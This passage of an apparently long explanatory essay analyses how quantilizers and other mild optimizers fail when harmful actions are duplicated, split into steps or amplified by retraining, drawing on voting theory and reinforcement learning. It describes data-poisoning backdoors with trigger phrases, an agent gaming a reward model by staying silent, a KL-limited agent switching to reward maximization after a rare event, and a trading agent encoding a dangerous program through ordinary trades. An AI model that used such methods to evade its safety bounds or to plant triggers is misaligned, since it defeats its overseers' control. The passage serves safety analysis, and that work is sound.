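Even so, the models reproduced repeated passages far less often than the passages occur in the data. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, makes the same point and notes that duplicates make a model's output less diverse. These results also concern exact wording, and a model that has read one news story about market manipulation a thousand times may be able to recite it without being any more likely to manipulate a market.

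Passages that appear often on the web might be easier to learn for reasons other than repetition, so Kandpal and colleagues compared two models of the same size, one trained on data with exact repeats removed. Across a million samples from each, the one trained without repeats produced about a twentieth as much text copied from the training set.

Removing duplicates has limits, though. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that it reduces memorization of passages repeated up to about 100 times but not of passages repeated more often, possibly because the cleaning misses some near-duplicates. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) found that trivially different versions of a passage contribute to memorization almost as much as exact copies do. It added ten versions of a passage to the training data and measured how reliably a test could tell that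 the model had been trained on it. The score was 0.90 for exact copies and 0.87 when each version had four tokens (words or parts of words) replaced, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

It is less clear whether a large amount of other text can dilute the repeats. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Inserting 100 documents failed, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. The number of inserted examples also mattered more than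 their share when the researchers fine-tuned existing models.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found that a text's share of the training data does matter, since models remembered a text less well when the same number of copies were in a larger dataset. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and randomly assigned book passages, biographies and test questions to appear between 0 and 256 times. Random assignment separates the effect of repetition from that of a passage being easy to learn.

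The two experiments measured different things, which may explain the disagreement. Wei and colleagues tested recall of particular texts, while Souly and colleagues tested a response to a phrase that rarely occurs elsewhere. Extra clean text therefore does little to train that response away. Both groups found that the effect fades if training continues without the inserted text. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also found no single rule relating the amount of inserted text to its effect. In its experiments, the relation changed during training and with model size.

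Repetition can also make a model worse in general, and therefore worse at imitating the behaviour it is meant to copy. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) kept repeated documents at a tenth of all tokens and varied only how often each one recurred. An intermediate number of repeats did the most damage. At the largest scale, the worst setting wasted about a third of the computing power used for training.

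This route raises the risk only if the harmful behaviour recurs in the data, by accident or through someone's effort, and the cleaning misses it. Estimating γ(H) by sampling can also miss the behaviour. In the experiment with trigger phrases, the models behaved normally without the phrase, so samples from ordinary situations would have shown nothing wrong. The quantilizer's bound depends on γ(H) in the situation where the agent acts, and γ(H) may be much higher there.

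### The agent's own past actions

A developer may retrain the base model on logs that include the agent's own choices. Suppose the harmful action ranks first, q is 10 percent, and trusted traders take the harmful action 1 percent of the time. If a share m of each new training set comes from the agent and the rest from the traders, and the model learns the frequencies exactly, then

new γ(H) = (1 − m) × 1% + m × min(1, γ(H)/q).

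If the agent's share of the data, m, is 5 percent, γ(H) settles at 1.9 percent, and the agent does harm 19 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. If m is 20 percent, γ(H) rises from 1 percent to 2.8, 6.4 and then 13.6 percent over three rounds of retraining. It then exceeds q, and the agent is certain to choose the harmful action. The growth levels off early only if m is smaller than q, so the more selective the agent is, the smaller the share of data it can safely contribute.

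How the log counts actions also matters. If manipulating the market takes 50 orders, and retraining treats each order as a separate example, one harmful decision counts as much as 50 ordinary trades. Even with m at 5 percent, the agent would end up doing harm about 59 percent of the time.

The developer can cause this unintentionally, just by retraining on the agent's record without filtering out the harmful actions. That is an easy mistake to make when those actions score as successes. A quantilizer that scores only the immediate result of each action still has no incentive to influence the record. One that scores long-run results might, because its current actions affect the base distribution it will use later.

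### Why an imitator protects less than the person it imitates

A learned model can give a harmful action too much probability even if nobody has added anything to its data. Suppose the trusted trader would never manipulate the market, but a model of the trader gives manipulation a probability of 1 percent because the data are too limited to rule it out. A quantilizer with q = 10 percent may then manipulate the market 10 percent of the time, because the bound allows up to ten times the probability in the model. Ten times the trader's own probability would be zero.

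Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* about agents that have to keep their KL divergence from a base model small. An agent can be close to a model that is close to a person without being close to the person. Training makes the trader's divergence from the model small (about 0.01 here), and an agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it. Yet the agent's divergence from the trader is infinite, because the agent sometimes does something the trader never does.

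Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves and gives simpler ones more weight. For each hypothesis, there is another that predicts the same behaviour until some unprecedented event, and reward-maximizing behaviour from then on. Both fit all past data equally well. If describing the event and the new behaviour takes 20 extra bits, the second hypothesis keeps at least about a millionth of the first one's weight. The agent can wait for the event and then switch to maximizing reward, with a one-time increase in KL divergence of about 14 nats (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms).

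More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find. Cohen and colleagues proved that this happens extremely slowly.

They also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Its KL divergence from Mixtral over each conversation was limited to either 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the reward model scored the empty reply as neutral, which was good enough for the agent. Most of the divergence came early, when the agent switched to silence, and staying silent afterwards added very little.

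A budget of 10 nats allows an agent to always do something that the base model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that the teacher stays silent in even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind, so the agent had probably moved further from the human data than from the base model.

The result does not fully apply to quantilizers. A quantilizer's divergence from γ is at most ln(1/q), which is 2.3 nats at q = 10 percent. If it chooses among whole plans and the imitator gives a catastrophic plan one chance in a million, the quantilizer takes that plan at most once in 100,000 times, whereas an agent with a 14-nat budget could take it every time. But a quantilizer with a very small q loses this advantage. If the imitator predicts a person's usual behaviour well, its rare actions may mostly be its own mistakes, and the quantilizer will choose them much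 more often when they score well.

There are also reasons to doubt how far the theorem applies to real systems. The ideal imitator cannot run on any computer, and Cohen and colleagues accept that their models were too weak to test the theory directly. The silence seen in their experiment was bad teaching but far from catastrophic, and the experiment did not show that the highest-scoring behaviour is generally simple. In the comments on *explained simply quantilizers*, the beginners' introduction that prompted RamblinDash's question, one reader argued that anyone who trusts a language model to predict the safe distribution can already build a practical quantilizer from it. That is true if the model can be trusted to do this, which Cohen and colleagues dispute.

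They propose a more cautious imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true hypothesis is in the set, no action is more likely under the imitator than under the person, so a bound relative to the imitator also holds relative to the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

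Splitting a harmful action cannot raise its total probability under this imitator, because the lowest probabilities that any hypothesis gives each version never add up to more than the lowest total that any hypothesis gives all the versions together. But splitting can make the agent less useful. If one hypothesis predicts an order for 100 shares and another predicts an order for 101, each exact order may get a probability of zero, and the agent asks for help even though the hypotheses almost agree.

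### Dividing one plan into ordinary steps

An agent can also do harm through a sequence of actions that are each common under γ. This is a different problem from splitting, because the steps are not versions of one another, and merging variants would not help. A quantilizer that makes T choices in a row can multiply the probability of each step by up to 1/q, so for the whole sequence

Q(a₁, …, a_T) ≤ γ(a₁, …, a_T)/q^T.

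At q = 10 percent, the bound weakens from a factor of 10 for one choice to a factor of 1,000 for three. After nine choices, the agent could be certain to follow a plan that had a one-in-a-billion chance, without violating the bound.

Taylor gives an example in which an agent plays two games. In each game, the agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and that number is its score. The base distribution is uniform, q is 12.5 percent, and harm occurs only if both numbers are at least 0.875. An agent that quantilizes each game separately always picks numbers in that range, so it does harm 64 times as often as the base distribution. If it quantilizes over pairs of numbers, ranked by their sum, it does harm only 8 times as often as the base distribution.

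In another of Taylor's examples, a trading agent buys or sells one share every minute, and the trusted behaviour is to decide each trade by coin flip. A computer elsewhere records each sale as a 1 and each purchase as a 0, and after a million minutes it runs the recorded digits as a program. By choosing when to sell, the agent could write any program of that length, including a dangerous AI. Each trade is at most twice as likely as it would be under a coin flip, but coin flips would almost never produce the whole sequence.

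The bound does not weaken in this way if the games are independent and their harms add up. The expected harm of each step, and therefore the total, is then at most 1/q times its usual value. The bound can weaken when harm depends on a combination of steps. A designer could keep the single-choice bound by quantilizing over complete plans, but the number of possible plans grows quickly. The designer could instead make each step less selective. Keeping the overall factor at 10 requires a q of about 79 percent per step over ten steps and about 98 percent over 100 steps, which leaves little room to improve on the base distribution.

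Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, extended quantilization to agents that move through a series of states over time. The hidden harm attaches to states and adds up, and the designer knows only that its expected total under a trusted policy σ is at most some number η. Kosoy showed that the policy π with the best guarantee maximizes

E_π[R] − η × max_s Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s),

where R is the reward and Z_π(s) is the share of time that π spends in state s, with later times usually counting for less. The second term is the worst case, in which all the harm lies in the state that the agent visits most disproportionately. If trusted traders spend 0.1 percent of their time in a crashed market and the agent would spend 5 percent, the ratio is at least 50, however ordinary each step was. When later times count for less by a constant factor, an algorithm can compute such a policy in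 a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

Kosoy's method needs a known environment and a description of the state that includes whatever makes a combination harmful. In the million-minute example, the state would have to include the recorded file, and the number of possible files is astronomical. If the trusted policy σ comes from observed behaviour, adding clones of an action does not affect the result, because σ still visits each state as often as before. If σ picks evenly from a list of actions, clones can change how often it visits each state, and splitting becomes a problem again.

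Kosoy has also suggested quantilizing over short intervals, with the user's behaviour as the base distribution. In each interval the agent aims only for a position that the user would rate as likely to lead to success, so it has no long-term target of its own to pursue through a series of ordinary steps. Kosoy expects such an agent to play chess much better than the user but worse than a program that simply tries to win.

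## What voting theory has proved about cloned candidates

Elections have a similar problem, because the winner can depend on how many similar candidates stand. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, begins with an example from childhood. At 12, Tideman ran for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle and, after a quick calculation, nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte. Tideman won with 13 votes, against 12 for Michelle and 11 for Charlotte. If Charlotte's supporters all ranked Michelle second, Michelle would have won 23 to 13 without Charlotte on the ballot.

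Voting theorists have since worked out which rules resist this trick. These rules do not carry over directly to AI agents, because an election combines many voters' rankings, while a quantilizer has only one ranking, by proxy utility. But one of the rules suggests a useful picture of the base distribution γ as a box of ballots.

### What makes two candidates clones

Tideman considers elections in which each voter ranks the candidates. A group of two or more candidates (but not all of them) is a clone set if no voter places an outsider between two members of the group or level with any of them. Clones are therefore next to each other on every ballot, but voters may have strong preferences among them and disagree about which is best.

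A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone from the ballot never changes whether the winner comes from the clone set or whether any particular outsider wins. This is close to the clone test for agents, which also depends only on the group's total, not on how the members share it.

This definition depends on how voters rank the candidates, not on what the candidates are like. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, justify it by picturing candidates as points in a space of attributes. If candidates are at the same point, no voter will rank anyone else between them. Some possible voter would separate candidates at different points, but perhaps nobody with those preferences voted. Staying together on every ballot is therefore evidence that candidates are similar, though weak evidence when there are few voters.

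### Three ways for a rule to fail

Clones can hurt their own group, help it, or change which of the other candidates wins. In Tideman's class election, they hurt their own group. The election used plurality voting, in which each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins, so two similar candidates split their supporters' votes.

The second failure is closer to RamblinDash's worry. Under Borda's rule, a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below them on each ballot. Suppose three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A. A wins by 3 points to 2. B's supporters then nominate B′, whom every voter ranks just below B:

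| Ballots | A | B | B′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 voters: A, B, B′ | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 voters: B, B′, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B now wins by 7 points to 6, although no voter has changed how they rank A and B. Adding the new candidate gives B an extra point on all five ballots but gives A one on only three.

Larger majorities only require more clones. If a share p of the voters prefer A, and B's supporters add k candidates whom everyone ranks just below B, then B wins when

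k > (2p − 1)/(1 − p).

Nine extra candidates overturn a 90 percent majority, and 99 overturn a 99 percent majority. The trick depends on the voters agreeing that the new candidates are worse than B. If voters were evenly divided between B and B′, adding B′ would not help B catch up with A.

According to *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025), the standard way of training a reward model on human comparisons is closely related to Borda's rule and is sensitive to near-duplicates. Replacing Borda's count of lower-ranked options with a measure over options could remove this sensitivity, but someone would first have to decide when two options are the same.

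In the third failure, clones change the result even though none of them wins. A common version of Copeland's rule gives a candidate one point for each rival they beat head to head and takes one away for each rival who beats them. Suppose one voter ranks A, B, C, another ranks B, C, A, and two rank C, A, B. C beats A and ties with B, for a score of 1. A beats B but loses to C, for a score of 0, so C wins. If two clones of B join the election, A beats them too and rises to 2 points. C ties with them and stays at 1, so A wins. An agent with this flaw could switch from a harmless action to a harmful one because someone added copies of a third action that the agent would never choose.

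### Why head-to-head comparisons help

Tideman examined 13 rules and found only two that were independent of clones. One declares a tie whenever the leading candidates beat each other in a circle. The other is the alternative vote, also known as instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those ballots to the voters' next choices. When it eliminates a clone, the ballots go to the other clones, so the group keeps its votes. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer later proved that the alternative vote is the only runoff rule based on scoring that has an independence-of-clones property. But it can eliminate a Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head.

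Tideman wanted a rule that always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one, and looked for it among rules that use a table of head-to-head margins. Adding a clone repeats a row and a column of this table, because the clone does as well against the other candidates as the original. The only new information is how the clones do against each other. Borda's rule adds up the margins in each row and Copeland's rule counts the wins, so repeated entries can change the scores under both. A rule that compares individual margins without adding or counting them is more likely to be unaffected by clones.

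One such rule, minimax, elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. It passes when clones come in pairs but can fail with three. In one of Tideman's examples, 27 voters rank four candidates, w, x, y and z, of whom the first three are clones. w beats x by 9 votes, x beats y by 13, and y beats w by 5. All three clones beat z by 3. The worst defeats are therefore 5 for w, 9 for x, 13 for y and 3 for z, so minimax elects z, even though z loses to every other candidate. If w withdraws, x beats both y and z and wins.

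Tideman's own rule, ranked pairs, sorts the head-to-head results by margin and accepts them from the largest down, skipping any that contradict those already accepted. In the example, it accepts x over y, then w over x. It skips y over w because the first two results already place w ahead of y. The remaining results put all three clones ahead of z, so w wins.

Schulze's method gives the same answer in a different way. It compares two candidates by the chains of wins that link them, and a chain is only as strong as its narrowest win. The chain from w through x to y has a strength of 9, while the best chain back from y to w has a strength of 5, so w is ahead of y. Comparing the other pairs in the same way makes w the winner. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) describes the method as a slight modification of minimax and proves that it is independent of clones. The two methods agree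 in almost 99 percent of simulated elections. As of October 2026, more than 200 organizations, with over four million members in total, were using Schulze's method.

Tideman thought the cases in which minimax fails were so unlikely that most electorates could ignore them. That may be reasonable for a club electing a chair, but an adversary who can nominate any number of candidates could look for those cases.

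Tideman's proof that ranked pairs is independent of clones covered only elections in which certain margins are all different and none is zero. Zavist and Tideman then found an election with nine voters and seven candidates in which many margins are equal, and one candidate can win only if a clone of another candidate is on the ballot. They fixed this by using one voter's ranking to order the tied results. Clones are next to each other on that voter's ballot too, so the tie-break cannot put another candidate between them. With this addition, ranked pairs is independent of clones in every case.

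Breaking a tie by choosing among the tied candidates with equal probability rewards a group of clones for having more members, as it does when a maximizer breaks ties at random. Tideman instead picks a voter at random and elects the tied candidate that voter ranks highest.

Tideman considered finding the clones first, removing all but one from each set, and then using any voting rule, but rejected this method because the result can change abruptly. Suppose a million voters rank B and B′ next to each other, and one more voter puts A between them. B and B′ are then no longer clones, so the system stops merging them, and one ballot may change the winner. An agent that merged only exact copies of an action would have the same weakness.

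### Which clone should win

A voting rule can satisfy independence of clones and still choose a poor member of the right group. Suppose four voters rank A, B′, B in that order, three rank B, B′, A, and two rank B′, B, A. B and B′ are clones, and five of the nine voters prefer both to A. The alternative vote eliminates B′ first, because it has only two first choices, and then elects B over A by 5 to 4, even though six of the nine voters prefer B′ to B.

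A stronger requirement, composition consistency, excludes this. A rule that meets it gives the same result as a two-stage election in which voters first choose between groups, with each clone set counting as one candidate, and then choose within the winning group. In the example, such a rule must elect B′, and ranked pairs does. If a rule chooses at random, each clone's probability of winning must equal the group's probability multiplied by the clone's probability in an election held within the group alone.

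Both requirements affect strategic nomination, in which people decide who stands in order to influence the result. Suppose a candidate most wants to win and, failing that, wants a fellow clone to win. Under plurality, standing might split the vote and let an outsider win. Standing is always safe if the rule is independent of clones, but the candidate has to understand the rule well enough to see this. Composition consistency makes the safety of standing more obvious, because the organizers can hold the election in two stages and let the candidate decide after the group has won. At that point, the worst result of standing is that a fellow clone wins, which is also the best result of staying out.

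Choosing in two stages would also help against a system that proposes candidate actions to an agent. If the agent first chooses a kind of action and then a version of it, submitting a thousand versions of market manipulation does not make manipulation more likely to be chosen. The second stage hardly matters for true clones, but it starts to matter when the versions differ in ways that people care about.

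### Rules that choose by lottery

Some voting rules choose at random, as mild optimizers do. The simplest is random dictatorship, which picks one voter at random and elects that voter's first choice. It is independent of clones because a voter whose first choice is in a clone set will still have a first choice in that set however many of the other clones are on the ballot. The set's total probability of winning is the share of voters whose first choice is in it, so adding clones doesn't change that probability.

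Random dictatorship is not composition-consistent, though. In the election with nine voters, it elects A with probability 44 percent, B with 33 percent and B′ with 22 percent. Composition consistency would give B′ about 37 percent and B about 19 percent, because most voters prefer B′ to B. Random dictatorship uses only first choices, so how A's four supporters rank B and B′ doesn't affect the result.

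Maximal lotteries use more of this information. Suppose two players each name a candidate, and the first player wins or loses the margin by which their candidate beats or loses to the other's. A maximal lottery is a way of naming a candidate at random that does not lose on average, whatever the opponent names. In Tideman's election with four candidates, it gives w a probability of 13/27 (48 percent), x 5/27 (19 percent), y 9/27 (33 percent) and z zero. Against an opponent who names x, for example, a player using the lottery wins 9 when it draws w and loses 13 when it draws y, which averages to zero. The three clones, w, x and y, have a combined probability of 100 percent, the same as any one of them would have had without the other two.

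A maximal lottery always exists, and there is only one when the number of voters is odd. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), which uses voting rules to compare AI agents, notes that linear programming can find one efficiently.

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, proved that among rules that use lotteries, only maximal lotteries satisfy both composition consistency and population consistency. Population consistency means that if two separate electorates would both accept the same lottery, the combined electorate accepts it too. They describe the two requirements as protection against an organizer who divides up the voters or adds similar candidates to get a particular result. No rule that avoids lotteries satisfies both, given some mild conditions such as not leaving too many elections tied. Random dictatorship satisfies population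 consistency and the weaker requirement about clones, but it does not always elect a Condorcet winner.

The original proof described an electorate by the share of voters with each ranking. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extended the theorem to elections with a definite number of voters. The theorem still needs an unlimited supply of possible candidates, because other rules can also meet both requirements when the supply is finite. This assumption is natural enough for actions, since one can always add another trivial variant.

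### Why one ranking is not enough

If the proxy utility is the only voter, an agent that uses one of these clone-proof rules to choose its actions becomes a maximizer, because each rule picks the top-scoring action. That action beats every other action head to head, so ranked pairs, Schulze's method and maximal lotteries all choose it. It is also the only voter's first choice, so random dictatorship and the alternative vote choose it too.

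This happens because any run of neighbouring actions in a single ranking is a clone set. In the earlier trading example, the agent ranks market manipulation first, an unusually clever trade second, an ordinary trade third and holding last. Nothing ranks between manipulation and the clever trade, so they are clones by Tideman's definition. The definition can also miss real copies. If eleven copies of a harmful action score 100 and an unrelated harmless action also scores 100, the copies are not a clone set, because the harmless action ties with them.

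Another clone-proof rule would not solve the problem. If a clone-proof rule picks the better of two actions when given a single ranking, it also picks the best of any larger set. With 100 actions, for example, the 99 below the best one form a clone set, so removing one of them cannot change whether the best action wins. We can keep removing them until only one is left. The best action wins against that one, so it must also have won against all 99.

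Choosing at random does not help much either. Suppose a rule picks the better of any two actions with probability p. With 100 actions, the 99 below the best are clones of one another, so the best still has probability p. The 99 above the worst are also clones, so the worst has probability 1 − p. These probabilities sum to 1, so the 98 actions in between are never chosen. A clone-proof rule that uses only a single ranking and treats every pair of actions alike must either maximize or mix the best action with the worst. It cannot spread its choice over the top tenth, as a quantilizer does.

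Several rankings would separate more of the actions. Suppose a second ranking, by legality, puts the clever trade first, then the ordinary trade, holding, and manipulation. Manipulation and the clever trade are no longer clones, because the other two actions come between them. But the clever trade, the ordinary trade and holding are next to each other in both rankings, so they still count as clones. Being clones in Tideman's sense would be good evidence that two actions were really the same only if there were many varied rankings.

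### Reading the base distribution as ballots

The people whose behaviour γ describes could serve as the voters. Suppose 1,000 trusted traders each write down the one action they would take. Ten would manipulate the market, 60 would make an unusually clever trade, 330 would make an ordinary trade, and 600 would hold. An action's base probability is then its share of the ballots, and sampling from γ is the same as random dictatorship.

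Before drawing a ballot at random, a quantilizer sorts the ballots by the proxy utility of the actions on them and keeps only the best-scoring fraction q. At q = 10 percent it keeps 100 ballots: all ten for manipulation, all 60 for the clever trade, and 30 of those for an ordinary trade. It therefore manipulates the market 10 percent of the time, as in the original example.

The other sampling rules can also be described as drawing ballots. Best-of-n draws n ballots with replacement and follows the one with the highest score. The softmax policy draws a single ballot, with higher-scoring ballots more likely to be drawn.

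Suppose someone discovers a thousand more ways to manipulate the market, all with the same score as the original. The ten traders who would manipulate it may choose different versions, but they still have only ten ballots. Those ten are still among the 100 that the quantilizer keeps, so it does harm 10 percent of the time, as before. Even if the new versions score differently, the ten traders can't cast more than ten of the 100 ballots kept, so the chance of harm can't exceed 10 percent. This limit is Taylor's bound, γ(H)/q.

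The argument depends on new variants adding no new ballots. A base distribution that gives every listed action equal weight breaks this condition completely, because each listed action in effect adds a ballot for itself. Repeated documents in a language model's training data can also act as extra ballots for whatever they describe, and retraining a model on the agent's own record gives the agent ballots too. A designer who wants this protection has to count people, or separate decisions by people, rather than descriptions of actions.

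The variants must also attract only voters who would have chosen the original. Suppose someone finds a way to manipulate the market without regulators detecting it, and ten traders who would otherwise have held now choose it. Manipulation now has 20 ballots, and the quantilizer does harm 20 percent of the time. This is not splitting in the usual sense, because those ten traders would rank holding between the new method and the detectable one, so the two are not clones by Tideman's definition. The trusted people have become more willing to do harm, and the base distribution should reflect that.

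People who don't care what they choose are another problem. Suppose 100 of the traders have no opinion and pick at random from a printed list of the four actions. About 25 will pick manipulation. If the list instead has eleven versions of manipulation and one of each other action, about 79 will. Asking people to describe what they would do, without showing them a list, avoids this problem, as does observing what they did, provided nobody else drew up their options.

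A practical system would also need ballots for situations that no trader has faced. A learned model would have to predict those ballots, so the number cast for manipulation would be only as reliable as the model.

Even with honest ballots, a fixed total can still be large. With N ballots, a quantilizer follows any one of them with probability at most 1/(qN). For 1,000 traders and q = 10 percent, this maximum is 1 percent, which limits the damage one malicious trader can do. At q = 0.1 percent, the quantilizer keeps only the ballot with the highest-scoring action, so one trader can decide the result by naming a harmful action that scores high enough.

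Traders who know how the system works may also have reasons to misreport what they would do. Brandl and colleagues cite a theorem by Allan Gibbard, which implies that random dictatorship is the only rule under which voters never gain by lying and the winner is never an option that everyone likes less than some other. Under a quantilizer, voters can gain by lying because it discards low-scoring ballots. The 600 traders who would hold have no influence at q = 10 percent, so a cautious trader might do better to name a fairly safe trade that scores high enough to be kept. This is less of a concern if γ comes from records of ordinary behaviour made before anyone planned to build the agent.

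Maximal lotteries have stronger guarantees than random dictatorship, but using them to set γ would require full rankings and could leave a quantilizer with very few actions to choose from. Here, 600 of the 1,000 traders rank holding first, so holding beats every other action head to head and the maximal lottery always chooses it. A quantilizer with this base distribution could only hold. Maximal lotteries commonly give probability to very few candidates, on average fewer than four in simulations that Brandl and colleagues cite, with up to 30 standing. Random dictatorship makes less use of people's preferences, but it gives uncommon actions some probability, and a quantilizer needs some of those actions to do better than the typical trader.

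## Deciding when two actions count as the same

Counting trusted people's choices as ballots protects against splitting without anyone having to recognize the different versions of an action. But a design that takes its candidates from a separate program, or gives each entry on a list its own weight, needs a test for whether two actions count as the same. Designers who want to estimate γ(H) also need one, because they must decide which recorded actions belong to the harmful group.

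Suppose an agent pays a company's bills, and its proxy utility is the number of invoices it settles. The company owes a supplier $9,000, and the supplier's account number is 4417. A fraudster has written to the company asking it to pay into account 4471 instead. The harmful action is sending the order "Pay $9,000 to account 4471" at 10:00. The table compares this order with four others.

| Other order | Same text | Same command | Same effects | Same proxy utility | Same description by a person |
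|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Transfer 9,000 dollars to 4471", at 10:00 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Pay $9,000 to account 4471", at 10:01 | Yes | Yes | By evening | Yes | Yes |
| "Pay $9,001 to account 4471", at 10:00 | No | No | Almost | Yes | Probably |
| "Pay $9,000 to account 4417", at 10:00 | No | No | No | Yes | Only if they overlook the account |

The first two orders are clones of the harmful action for most purposes, and the third is a near-duplicate. The last is the payment the company wants to make. It differs from the harmful order only by two swapped digits, so text-similarity software would rate it as closer to the harmful order than the reworded version in the first row is.

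### The same command

Comparing commands instead of text keeps rewording from making one action count as several. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, define an agent's action as the operation the software executes together with its arguments, such as the amount and the account. They add up the probabilities of all the language model outputs that lead to the same action to get that action's probability. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) uses a similar test to compare agents that reach the same tools through different interfaces, but first puts the arguments into a standard form, so that "$9,000.00" and "9,000 dollars" would match.

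This test takes little compute, and rewording alone cannot get around it, but small changes to the arguments or extra steps can. Varying a payment from $9,000.00 to $9,000.99 gives a hundred different commands, and checking the account balance before paying gives a different sequence of commands from paying directly.

Even with a correct list of equivalent outputs, an estimate of γ(H) made with one input format may be wrong for another. Mu and colleagues took a model they had trained on web tasks and reversed the order of the fields in its input, without changing what the fields contained or which actions were best. The model's most probable action changed in 52 percent of situations, and its success rate fell from 85.0 to 19.2 percent.

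Two identical commands can also be different actions if the agent sends them one after the other. Sending the payment order twice costs the company $18,000. *LAMB* (2026), which classifies the wasted actions of language-model agents, does not count repetition itself as waste, because an agent may need to pick up several objects in a row or inspect a room again after something has changed. A test of sameness should therefore compare actions available in the same situation.

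### The same effects

Reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and reward, has an exact definition of when two actions have the same effect. If nothing is random, actions a and b are redundant in state s when f(s, a) = f(s, b), where f(s, a) is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s.

Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how redundant actions affect a common training method that pays agents a bonus for varying their actions. Suppose an agent has three actions, two of which lead to the same place. The bonus encourages it to take each action a third of the time, so it goes to that place two thirds of the time. Baram and colleagues reward variety in the next state instead. The usual bonus for action a is −log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes it. They replace this with

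−log[π(a|s) + η(s, a)],

where η(s, a) is the total probability of all the other actions that lead to the same next state. The bonus now treats redundant actions as one, and the agent earns most by going to each of the two places half the time.

Finding η seems to require a model that can predict the next state, which is hard in a complex environment. Baram and colleagues instead trained a model to guess which action the agent had taken, given the states before and after. If two actions lead to the same state, the model cannot rule out either, so it gives both some probability.

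They tested the method in a simulated building with four rooms. The agent started at the bottom right and had 100 steps to reach a goal at the top left, but its list of actions contained many copies of "Right". With 35 copies and one each of the other three directions, an agent that picked at random from the list would go right 92 percent of the time. As the number of copies grew, the standard agent stopped reaching the goal, while the agent with the new bonus still reached it. The method also improved scores on several Atari games when the list contained every possible pair of moves. With simulated robots, it helped when rewards were rare and made little difference when they were frequent. The copies were all accidental, though, and nobody was choosing actions to get past the test.

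*Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) broadens the definition of redundancy to include actions that leave the state unchanged, such as trying to pick something up when nothing is there. In one of its tests, an agent in a maze moves by switching on any combination of evenly spaced thrusters. With four thrusters, the 16 combinations produce only nine different outcomes, and four of the combinations leave the agent where it is.

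Requiring exactly the same next state is too strict for the payment orders at 10:00 and 10:01, because the bank's records differ by a minute. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a looser definition that first groups the states. Two actions then count as the same if they earn the same reward and have the same probability of leading to each group. If the designer groups states by the balance of every account at the end of the day, the two orders count as the same.

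The result then depends on what the designer includes in the state. If the state records only the company's balance, paying the supplier and paying the fraudster have the same effect, since each takes $9,000 out of the account and settles one invoice. Looking further ahead would distinguish them, because the unpaid supplier will eventually complain. But *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that comparing everything that could follow from two situations is impractical, because it involves infinitely long sequences of actions.

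### Equivalent actions in GFlowNets

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object step by step and is trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to its reward. Chemists can use one to propose molecules, represented as graphs with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Attaching an atom at either of two symmetrical positions gives the same molecule, so the two steps are equivalent. *Baking Symmetry into GFlowNets* (2024) gives an example in which three steps lead to the same graph. A program that treats them as different makes the flow of probability to that graph three times too large.

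Kim, Lee and Oh (2025), in *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets*, calculated the size of the resulting error. Let |Aut(G)| be the number of ways to relabel the nodes of a graph G without changing its connections. An uncorrected model that adds one node at a time produces G with probability proportional to R(G)/|Aut(G)|, where R is the reward, so it produces symmetrical graphs too rarely.

In their simplest experiment, the model started with six separate nodes and added edges until it had a connected graph. There are 112 such graphs, each with a reward of 1, so the model's estimate of the total reward should have been 112. Without a correction, it was 26,706. This is almost exactly 26,704, the number of connected graphs if the six nodes are labelled and each labelling is counted separately. A graph with no symmetry has 720 labelled versions, while the graph that joins every pair of nodes has only one.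 The uncorrected model therefore produced each graph with no symmetry about 720 times as often as the fully joined graph, though they should have been equally likely.

Kim and colleagues remove the error by multiplying each finished graph's reward by |Aut(G)|. This takes one calculation per graph, whereas comparing the results of every possible step would take many. In the six-node experiment, the corrected estimate was 112.

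The error reverses when the model builds molecules from ready-made fragments, because a symmetrical fragment offers more equivalent places to attach the next one. In 5,000 molecules, the uncorrected model used the ring-shaped fragment cyclohexane 5,220 times, compared with 1,042 for the corrected model.

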